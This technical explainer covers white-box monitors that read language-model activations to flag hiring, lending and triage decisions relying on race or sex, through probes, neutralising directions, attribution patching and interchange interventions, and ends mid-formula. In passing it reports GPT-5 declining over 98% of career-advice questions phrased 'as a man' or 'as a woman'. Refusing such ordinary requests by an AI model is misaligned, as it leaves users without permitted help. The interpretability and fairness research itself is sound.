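# White-Box Runtime Monitors for Reliance on Protected Attributes in Automated Hiring, Lending and Triage

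## What is a white-box monitor for reliance on a protected attribute?

A white-box monitor for reliance on a protected attribute is software that reads an AI model's internal numbers while the model processes a job application or loan application, or ranks a patient by urgency. It raises an alarm if the result seems to depend on the applicant's or patient's race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic whose use in decisions the law forbids or limits. Researchers have built most of the parts, but nobody appears to have deployed a complete monitor.

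Suppose an employer's recruitment software gives a language model a résumé for an IT support job, with a woman's name at the top, and instructs the model to act as a screening agent and answer Yes (interview) or No. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models in much this way, on real résumés. The model computes a number for every word that could come next, and if "No" gets a higher number than "Yes", the software files a rejection. Just before that, a monitor would copy some of the model's internal numbers, use them to compute a single score for how much the applicant's sex mattered, and compare the score with a preset threshold. If the score is over the threshold, the decision waits until a person has looked at it; otherwise it goes out.

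A white-box monitor has access to a model's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs, which are all a black-box test can use. A runtime monitor checks live cases one at a time, before each result takes effect, whereas an audit runs the model on a batch of test cases and reports on the batch.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized Google model that anyone can download, has 48 of them. Each layer adds something to the list and passes it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the rule in a form that simplifies to

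*h*(k) = *h*(k − 1) + *a*(k) + *m*(k)

Here *h*(k) is the list after layer k. The term *a*(k) comes from the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, so a name at the top of a résumé can affect the numbers at the end, where the answer begins. The term *m*(k) comes from a second module, which transforms the information already at that position. The numbers in *h* are called activations, and ordinary software discards them once the answer has been produced.

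A single activation seldom means much alone, because one unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers mostly look at directions instead. A list of 4,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Run many applications with women's names and many with men's names through the model, average the points in each group, and the arrow between the two averages is an attribute direction:

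*d* = (average *h*, female-signalled) − (average *h*, male-signalled)

For a new application, multiplying *h* and *d* number by number and adding up the products shows how far the application lies along that arrow. A probe is a slightly more general version of the same idea: a small classifier that learns its own weights *w* and offset *b* from labelled examples and outputs

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

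where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor flags a case when *p* exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases and also sets off more false alarms. Probes can be far more elaborate than this, but Barez and colleagues advise keeping them simple, since a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

Software for running these monitors on live traffic is recent. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library in which the operator writes a short file naming the layer, the position in the text and the probe. The library delivers the activations to the probe, which returns a verdict of continue, flag or abort. The operator can also set a time limit and choose whether to let the answer through or block it when a probe misses that limit. In hiring this is a policy choice, because under a blocking rule a crashed probe stalls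 applications.

On vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, an abort takes effect at least one token after the probe fires. That delay matters little when a chatbot is writing a long harmful answer, but a screening decision may be only one token long, so the model may have already produced the "No" by then. The recruitment software, outside the model, therefore has to hold the decision. This should be easy enough, because nobody needs a hiring decision within milliseconds.

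### Presence, reliance and decisive reliance

A probe for sex would fire on almost any résumé with a woman's name on it, whether or not her sex affected the model's answer. A monitor built on such a probe alone would send almost every female applicant to manual review. A monitor for reliance must therefore distinguish information the model merely represents from information it uses to reach its answer.

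*Presence* means that the attribute can be read from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or of White Americans. The distance between the two groups' average activations grew from close to zero at the first layer to about 1,200 at the next-to-last, which was roughly 1% of the size of the activations themselves. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, so race was present in the activations but made almost no difference to approvals on average.

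*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing for this gap by deleting the property from the activations and checking whether the model's performance on its main task changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many separate features and deleted them in groups. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output much more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have no effect on what the model does.

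*Reliance* means that the model's score for a given case would differ if its internal representation of the attribute were neutral. Average hiring rates can't show this for a single case, but they do show that attributes affect scores. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models choose between candidates for 177 occupations, with sex, race and disability stated outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, also in favour of women and Black candidates, when they added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. A monitor that checked only for harm to the groups that human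 employers have historically turned away would miss most of these effects.

*Decisive reliance* means that the outcome would change if the model did not rely on the attribute. Suppose the woman's résumé gets a Yes-minus-No score of −0.4, so the answer is No. The monitor then repeats the computation with the part of the activations that lies along the sex direction set to a midpoint between the two groups, a step called neutralising. The score is now +0.1, so the answer changes to Yes and the reliance on her sex was decisive. If the two scores had been −2.0 and −1.5, the model would have relied on her sex just as much, but the answer would have been No in both cases.

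Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage pairs contain something close to a real example. In 22 of the 1,500 pairs, the two applications got different outcomes. The model approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name in 10. These nearly cancel, so the overall gap is indistinguishable from zero, but in each of the 22 pairs the name decided the outcome. Race may not explain all 22, because any change of name slightly alters the model's calculations, and a borderline application might also flip between two White-associated names. A monitor of individual decisions would have to distinguish such cases from reliance on race, which a group average cannot do.

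It would also take more compute than an ordinary probe, which needs little because it reads activations the model has already computed. Neutralising means running part of the model again with altered activations. *Undercurrent* is built to read activations and does not include this step.

### Which decision systems have activations to read

Language models have spread furthest in hiring. Karvonen and Marks give as examples LinkedIn and Indeed, whose systems process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, and the recruitment start-ups Mercor and Paradox. Only whoever runs the model can monitor it from the inside. An employer that sends résumés to OpenAI or Anthropic over the internet receives only the model's answers, not its activations, so only the developer could run the monitor. An employer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can read all of the activations. *Linguistic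 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six downloadable models including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, says such models are rapidly entering hiring pipelines.

In lending, by contrast, language models are not standard as standalone credit models and usually do worse than established methods on tabular data, according to Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England. Many credit models are regressions or decision trees, which have no hidden layers and do not need probing. A basic regression score is a sum of inputs multiplied by fixed weights, so anyone with the model can work out how much each input contributed to a refusal. With a tree, they can change an input and follow the new path. These checks do not show whether a permitted input, such as a postcode, acts as a proxy for race. Answering that requires data about applicants.

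Some systems are hybrids, in which a language model extracts information from documents and a conventional model does the scoring. A monitor could watch the language model, but it would also need to trace any effect of the protected attribute through to the conventional model's score. For example, if the language model's rating of "employment stability" carried some information about sex, a downstream regression would use that rating like any other input.

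Medical tools divide in much the same way, since a language model that ranks patients from nurses' notes has activations and a points score computed from pulse and blood pressure has none. Clinical decisions are also harder to monitor because relying on sex or age is often correct. Abdominal pain in a woman of 25 has possible causes that it does not have in a man of 70, and a monitor that held every such case would be a nuisance or worse.

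### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main theories of discrimination, and a monitor's reading bears on them differently.

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who says he does not like women in the workplace and will hire a man.

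Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. This requirement excludes far more women than men, and it may be unnecessary if workers could use step stools.

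The nearest European and British terms to disparate treatment and disparate impact are direct and indirect discrimination. A reliance monitor's output looks more like evidence of disparate treatment, because it concerns one person and one attribute. The fit is awkward because a model has no purposes in the ordinary sense.

### What exists today

Companies already run probes on live systems. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes that detect misuse into Gemini. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites another deployment at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, where probes look for personal data. Both kinds of probe only need to detect whether something is present in the activations. If a request for help with a cyberattack is present, that is reason enough to act, almost regardless of what the model would have done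 with it. An equally accurate probe for race or sex would not show whether the model relied on that attribute.

Vendors' live fairness monitoring tools work from outside the model. DataRobot's manual page *Fairness* describes a dashboard that scores a model's predictions for each class of a protected feature, tracks the scores over time and shows which class has fallen below a set threshold. Such a tool can show that women are getting fewer approvals this month, but it cannot identify which women would have been approved if the model had not relied on their sex.

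There is no known public record of a company or public body running an internal probe for reliance on a protected attribute, though a firm could do so without announcing it. The closest work is experimental. Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and sex directions in models' activations while the models screened résumés. They aimed to remove the influence of race and sex from every decision, and did not flag the decisions where it had mattered. To illustrate what automated auditing tools might do, Barez and colleagues sketch one that would probe a model for gender, then push its activations along the gender direction to see whether the output changed.

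## Do models register an applicant's race or sex when nobody states it?

Models usually do register an applicant's race or sex when nobody states it. Researchers have read sex, race and social class from the activations of language models given only a name, a job or a favourite sport, and have read race from networks given only an X-ray. These results show that the information is present in the models. It is harder to establish whether the models also relied on it, and radiology researchers still disagree about that.

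### Training a probe and checking it

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote labelled examples for their probes in which an invented user explicitly states their sex, race and class, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They ran each message through a model and saved the activations at the last token in every layer. For each attribute at each layer, they trained a separate logistic regression to output a value close to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. They trained on four-fifths of the messages and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. The best layer was the 20th of 40 in one model and the 33rd of 40 in another, so anyone building a monitor has to repeat this search for each model.

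The message includes the neighbour because, without her, a probe could score well by reacting to the word "rich" anywhere in the text. A résumé poses the same problem when a male applicant writes that he mentored young women.

A high score does not prove that the model organises its activations by sex, because a flexible probe might simply memorise which names go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to reproduce those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

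selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the model. The equivalent check for a sex probe would be to label each name, such as Emily or Greg, by coin toss. The check can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels even though a different test had ranked it the most selective, which suggests that the model's own representations can sometimes help with a random task.

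The words alone may also be enough to predict the label. The usual way to check is to count the words in each text, give rare words more weight, and fit the same kind of regression to the counts instead of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes this method clearly. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports such a comparison for a task with ten emotions, where guessing scores 10%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, word counts scored 54.6%, and the best probe scored 63.6%, so word counts alone achieved most of the best probe's improvement over guessing. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), word counts did better than the activations, and adding the activations to the word counts helped in none of 22 models.

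On résumés with names at the top, a word counter would probably also identify race or sex very well, since it needs only a list of first names. Training the probe on one kind of cue and testing it on another is more informative.

### From stated attributes to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran that test on four downloadable models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. They used 2,500 synthetic dialogues covering every combination of male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor, and translated a quarter of them into ten other languages. They also included 500 messages that disclosed none of these traits.

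A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC was above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo. It stayed high when users only implied the attribute ("as a father"), and it fell only slightly over another five or more turns of conversation.

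In the earlier tests, users had more or less stated their race or sex. The researchers then applied the same probes to messages containing only a name, using the 50 most common US first names for each sex and the 50 most common surnames for Black and for White Americans. In Magistral, AUROC was 0.989 for sex and 0.984 for race, and results were similar in the other models. A classifier based on word counts and trained on the original dialogues would have had little information about a name like "Jamal", so this is decent evidence that the model represents a name typical of one race or sex much as it represents an outright statement. The probes would presumably score lower on less typical names.

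The models also associated occupations with sex and class. For 50 occupations, the researchers compared the probe's reading of sex with the share of women in that job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The reading of class followed hourly wages less closely, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS and about 0.4 for the other two. These associations probably come from the training text. In a sample of OLMo's training text, which is public, the share of women among people described in each job had a correlation of about 0.8 with the model's internal reading.

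Bouchaud and Ramaciotti first tested whether any of this affected answers by steering, which means pushing the activations along a direction and watching the output. Pushing along the race direction shifted a model's guess about where the user's parents came from between France and Nigeria. This shows that the direction can influence answers about ancestry, but not that it influences loan decisions.

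Their career test is closer to a real decision. They asked models to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female job for a user, across 200 pairs. The user's sex was not stated, but a stored note mentioned a sport the user played. GPT-5 recommended the male-typed job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was male-associated and in 62.5% when it was female-associated. When users asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to answer more than 98% of the time. GPT-OSS answered such questions, and the corresponding figures were 68.1% and 61.8%.

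Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that an inferred sex shapes advice as strongly as a stated one. Their evidence is limited, because the figures come from different models and the researchers could not read GPT-5's activations. A model may also link boxing with plumbing because the two appear together in its training text, without using its representation of sex. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) comes closer to linking that representation to a model's output. Its experiment put 470 first names into biographies stripped of names and pronouns, then asked models for the person's occupation. Models identified dietitians more reliably when the name was feminine, and pastors when it was masculine. The gender a model internally associated with a name partly predicted these differences, with exceptions.

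### Why deleting the name is not enough

Removing names from résumés before the model sees them takes away the strongest cue to an applicant's race or sex but leaves many weaker ones. A résumé without a name may still mention softball, a job as a nanny or a women's college, and a phrase in a clinical note may give similar cues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested 59 everyday items, including clothes, foods, vehicles and sports, that 398 Americans had earlier rated for their associations with sex, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered 80.3% of pairs the way people did for sex and race, and 68.3% for class, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

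Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, point out more generally that ignoring a protected attribute can fail because other features often encode it. A presence probe is modestly useful here, because an employer that has deleted applicants' names can run one to see how much information about sex remains.

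### The argument over X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, but they could not find the cue the networks used, so it could not be removed. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible, yet the networks reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays. Body-mass index alone gave only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65, so these factors did not explain the result. One-ninth of the image was usually enough. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making such models "colorblind" might be impossible.

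Later work has identified some of the cues that let models predict race from medical images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite findings that the distribution of grey levels in an X-ray is enough to predict race, and that technical settings such as the viewing angle contribute a good deal. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes race predictions largely to other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and reports that the predictions transferred poorly between institutions. A probe labelled "race" may therefore be partly detecting the equipment or the patient's other conditions.

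Gichoya and colleagues had trained their networks to detect race, but they also suspected that networks trained to detect disease were using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning behind that suspicion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They froze a disease-detection network and trained a new final layer, in effect a probe, to predict race from its activations. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80. The same method gave 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 even with a network whose weights were random.

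The photograph network had never processed a medical image, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. A similar score on the disease network is therefore not evidence that the disease network learned to do so. Glocker and colleagues argue that a model must encode race to use it, but that encoding race is not enough to show use. They found no strong evidence that their disease models used race, although the models were worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

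Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained thousands of networks with varied settings and found that those whose activations revealed more about demographics also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. For race, in networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. They saw this as confirmation that the models take demographic shortcuts, but some training settings might increase both the demographic information in the activations and the error gaps.

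Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried removing patient attributes from the activations of six networks, using 230,697 X-rays. Four of the networks were trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on a separate set of chest X-rays. The researchers subtracted the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from a given attribute, then retrained the disease classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost.

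| Attribute | AUROC for reading it | AUROC lost in disease detection after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

So the most readable attribute mattered least of the three. Accuracy gaps between racial groups averaged 0.069, and removing race hardly narrowed them. A model can evidently be less accurate for some racial groups than for others without using race in this sense, and a reliance monitor would not detect that.

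The removal was only linear, and a more flexible probe could still read sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91. Kim and colleagues also left their networks frozen, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the diagnoses, which gives a shortcut more opportunity to form. Both results could therefore be right. For the frozen networks, the evidence favours Glocker's view that being able to read an attribute easily from a network does little to show that the network uses it.

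### A live display of a chatbot's user model

The nearest precursor of a runtime monitor is a research prototype for chatbots. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat window with a panel that displayed probes' estimates of the user's age, sex, education and social class, and updated them during the conversation. The chatbot ran on Llama 2 Chat 13B, a downloadable model from Meta. The researchers lacked real conversations with suitable labels, so they trained the probes on conversations in which language models played the users. To take a reading, the software added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is", and the probe read the model's activations at the last token.

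On synthetic conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With 19 volunteers, accuracy for age, sex and education was 78% after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. A screening tool with that gap would be less reliable for women, who are among the people it is meant to protect.

One male volunteer kept getting suggestions for dresses while the panel showed him as female. The probe had his sex wrong, but it accurately showed how the model was treating him, which is more important for a monitor.

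Volunteers could also set an attribute by hand and regenerate the answer, which is a rough test of whether answers depend on that attribute. Three of them got more detailed replies after setting their sex to male, and another's ten-day Maldives itinerary shrank to eight days after he set his class to low. However, the directions that were best for reading an attribute were not the best for changing answers. On 30 questions where sex might matter, pushing along the reading probe's direction had the expected effect 80% of the time, compared with 93% for a probe trained at a different point in the text.

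### What two-way labels leave out

Most of these probes sort people into very few groups. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that Black/White and male/female don't capture how people differ. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations mixed gender identity with sexual orientation.

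A Black/White probe will still produce a number for an applicant called Nguyen, but the number has no clear meaning. An employer with many Asian or Hispanic applicants would need more probes and labelled examples to train them on. Until it had them, a lack of alerts about those applicants would not show that the model ignored their race or ethnicity.

### Alarms on fair decisions

A presence probe would flag fair decisions even if it were trained on better labels. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage pairs, a perfect race probe would flag all 1,500 applications with Black-associated names, including the 1,488 whose outcome the name did not worsen. A reviewer would have to open every file to find the other 12. Raising the threshold would not help much, because it would select the most distinctive names, which may not belong to the applicants whose race made a difference.

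## How can one decision's dependence on the attribute be measured?

A monitor can measure how much one decision depended on an applicant's sex by setting the model's internal representation of sex to a neutral value and recording how much the score changes. The calculation is simple, but choosing the neutral value is much harder, as is finding a direction in the activations that encodes sex without also encoding things an employer may properly consider.

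### The direction and the neutral point

Let *h* be the activations at one layer while the model processes an application, and let *f* stand for all the layers after it. Then *f*(*h*) is the final Yes-minus-No score, or margin, and a positive margin means an interview. The attribute direction is the difference between two groups' average activations, as before, but now rescaled to length 1:

*v* = (*r*(W) − *r*(M)) / ‖*r*(W) − *r*(M)‖

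Here *r*(W) and *r*(M) are the averages over applications with women's and men's names, respectively, and the double bars mean length. Karvonen and Marks add a step called whitening, in which they divide each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation before rescaling. This stops a few very variable activations from dominating the direction.

They place neutral halfway between the groups, at *m*, and an application's distance from neutral is then *a*:

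*m* = ½ (*v* · *r*(W) + *v* · *r*(M))

*a* = *v* · *h* − *m*

A positive *a* lies on the women's side. Neutralising means subtracting exactly that distance:

*h*′ = *h* − *a* *v*

This edit moves the part of *h* that lies along *v* to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *v* alone. It is a form of affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, developed to control when models refuse requests. Their general version is

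*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*) *v* + (*v* · *r*(M)) *v* + α (*r*(W) − *r*(M))

The edited application's position along *v* is the men's average when α = 0, the women's average when α = 1, and the midpoint between the two when α = ½.

A simpler edit would delete the component along *v* by setting it to zero. Marshall and colleagues argue that zero has no special meaning here, since typical activations are often far from it. In one of their models, deletion produced gibberish, while the affine edit produced normal sentences. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that Gemma-3 could no longer give valid answers after deletion.

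### Slope times distance

The cheapest score for several attributes at once uses the gradient ∇*f*(*h*), a list of how fast the margin would change with each activation. Multiplying it by *v* and adding up gives the slope along the attribute direction, and multiplying the slope by the distance gives an estimate of what the attribute contributed:

contribution ≈ (∇*f*(*h*) · *v*) × *a*

Suppose three women, A, B and C, apply for the same job, and each is 2.0 units from neutral. The slope is −0.3 for A and B, so each unit towards the women's side lowers their margin by 0.3. The slope is zero for C.

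| Applicant | Distance | Slope | Contribution of sex | Margin | Margin after neutralising | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | No becomes Yes |
| B | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −2.4 | Stays No |
| C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Stays No |

The model relied on sex equally for A and B, but this reliance changed the outcome only for A. A probe for sex would give the same reading for all three women, although the model did not rely on sex for C. Contributions can also be positive. For example, a woman at the same distance with a margin of +0.3 and a slope of +0.3 would lose her interview after neutralising.

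In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use the slope alone as an audit score. They move each test case to neutral, then to 11 evenly spaced points along the attribute direction, and fit a straight line to the outputs. Their score describes how the model generally responds to sex. A monitor also needs each applicant's distance from neutral, because the same slope implies a larger effect on the output for an applicant with a strongly feminine name than for one called Alex.

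Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse. *AtP* (2024) describes the same shortcut, called attribution patching, for comparing two inputs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. A monitor that compares each case with a fixed neutral point can skip the second forward pass, and the single backward pass then gives estimates for sex, race, age and disability at every layer. For one attribute at one layer, though, the shortcut saves little or no computation compared with rerunning the remaining layers, which gives the exact effect.

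The estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes between the applicant's position and neutral. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from a curvature term. If *c* is the curvature of the margin along *v*, then

*f*(*h*′) ≈ *f*(*h*) − slope × *a* + ½ *c* *a*²

If applicant A has a curvature of −0.25, her new margin is −0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, and she is still rejected. Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the slope estimate, which here gives 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

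They also offer a correction, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. For a single applicant, it would be simpler to rerun the layers. For heavy traffic, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) suggests measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the quick estimates of the rest.

### Neutralising and rerunning

The most direct score is the difference between the original margin and the margin after neutralising:

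reliance = *f*(*h*) − *f*(*h*′)

The reliance is decisive if *f*(*h*) and *f*(*h*′) have opposite signs. This test does not require a constant slope, and it matches the definition of reliance exactly if *v* and the neutral point are right.

The amount of extra computation depends on where the monitor makes the edit. If it edits only the last token at one layer, it can reuse the stored results for the rest of the résumé and recompute a single position, which takes very little computation. But later layers can then recover the applicant's sex from the name at the top of the résumé. Marshall and colleagues edit every token at a layer near the middle of the model, which means rerunning about half of the computation. Karvonen and Marks edit every token at every layer, which amounts to a second full pass. Checking four attributes separately this way would take about five times as much computation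 per decision as running the model unmonitored. An employer could probably afford this for hiring, where the model processes each résumé once.

### Swapping with another applicant

Instead of moving an applicant to a neutral point, a monitor can give her the value that another applicant actually produced:

*h*(swap) = *h* + (*v* · (*h*(other) − *h*)) *v*

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The result depends on the partner. Swapping applicant A with a woman at the same distance changes nothing, but swapping her with a man at −2.0 moves her by 4.0 and raises her margin from −0.2 to +1.0. A monitor would therefore need to average over a panel of partners, rerunning the remaining layers once for each.

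An attribute may also occupy more than one direction. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network to explain why single units can mislead. The network outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true. Each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of both inputs, equivalent to rotating the axes by 20 degrees, so swapping one unit's value between two runs gives the wrong answer. The swap works if the axes are first rotated back, which puts each input on its own axis.

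Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. It leaves the model frozen and adjusts a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix *P*, until swapping along them has the desired effect:

*h*(swap) = *h* + *P* *P*ᵀ (*h*(other) − *h*)

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied this to race in invented college and job applications. For each pair of profiles, they combined one profile's qualifications with the other's name and used the model's answer as the target. They then searched for the *P* that minimised the total mismatch (cross-entropy) between the answers after the swap and the targets. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the answer after the swap matches the target.

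The best subspace for the Gemma model had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, and the best one for the Llama model had 1,000 of 3,072. Subspaces this large could also hold a lot of information other than race. Finding a subspace also takes many forward and backward passes, and with the basic method, researchers must try different sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size during training.

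Training a subspace to change answers can exaggerate how much the model relies on it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions with a swap of the entire activation state, which involves no training. In a small Qwen model judging a film review, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the full swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the full swap moves the answer by 1 and the learned direction moves it by 3, the remaining parts must pull it back by about 2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to reproduce the actual size of the change instead of rewarding larger changes.

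A hiring monitor can use a name change as the reference for this comparison. If two résumés are identical except for names of the same token length, copying every activation in a layer from the second to the first must produce the second's output, so the effect equals that of changing the name in the input. If a learned race subspace typically moves the margin further than changing the name does, an auditor should suspect the training that produced the subspace. Geiger and colleagues also found that, in random networks that were very large relative to their inputs, the search produced directions that altered the answers in the intended way, although the networks had learned nothing.

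### Training a probe on decisions that flipped

An employer could also train a monitor directly on matched-pair tests. Before deployment, it would run each test application twice with only the name changed, label each pair by whether the decision flipped, and train a probe on the activations to predict that label. The probe would estimate the probability that changing the name would flip the decision, whereas a presence probe estimates the applicant's sex. Like any probe, it would add almost no computation at decision time.

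Collecting these labels takes many model runs, however. In the Bank of England researchers' mortgage test, 22 of 1,500 pairs flipped. At that rate, finding 1,000 flipped pairs would require testing about 68,000 pairs, or 136,000 runs of the model. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés whose outcome flipped with the demographic signal, but they used Claude 4 Sonnet, whose activations are not public.

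Such a probe could also score well just by detecting small margins, because applications near the threshold flip most easily. It would then flag applicants A and C alike, since both have a margin of −0.2. The training set therefore needs plenty of borderline cases that did not flip. It also needs swaps between two names of the same group, to remove cases that flip with any change of name. Predicting the change in margin would make better use of the data than predicting flips, because every pair would then supply information.

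| Score | Extra computing per decision | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope times distance | One backward pass for all attributes and layers | Average activations for each group |
| Neutralise and rerun | Up to one full pass per attribute | Average activations for each group |
| Swap | Part of a pass per partner | Average activations, or a search for a subspace |
| Probe trained on flips | One weighted sum | Two full passes per pair, for tens of thousands of pairs |

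Neutralising and rerunning is the best default for hiring and lending, where a second or two of delay is harmless. The slope can serve as a first filter when there are many attributes to check. But all of these scores can fail even when the software computes them correctly.

### When the direction carries more than sex

The most serious problem is entanglement, where the attribute direction overlaps with the direction for something legitimate. Suppose the model represents relevant experience along a direction *u* (also of length 1) and adds 1.5 to the margin for each unit. If *u* · *v* = −0.2, the slope along *v* is 1.5 × −0.2 = −0.3, the same as applicant A's. Neutralising "sex" moves her back by 2.0 along *v*, which raises her represented experience by 0.4 and her margin by 0.6. The monitor would report decisive reliance on sex when the edit had added experience she doesn't have.

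Such an overlap could arise if the women in the data used to build *v* had shorter careers on average. Building *v* from matched pairs helps because experience is identical within each pair. If the experience reading still changes with the name, the model is relying on gender, because it rates the same career differently for men and women.

Matched pairs do not correct the distance, though. As long as *u* and *v* overlap, a man with little experience will be placed too far towards the women's side, and neutralising will raise his score too. According to Cyberey and colleagues, if a model ignores gender when it assesses credit risk, the gender and credit-risk directions should be almost at right angles. But an overlap alone does not show whether the model is misusing gender or the gender direction has picked up part of credit risk.

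They check for entanglement by measuring how much each legitimate input matters before and after they steer along the gender direction. For an input *x* and a model output *y*, they compute a Sobol' index:

*S* = Var(E[*y* | *x*]) / Var(*y*)

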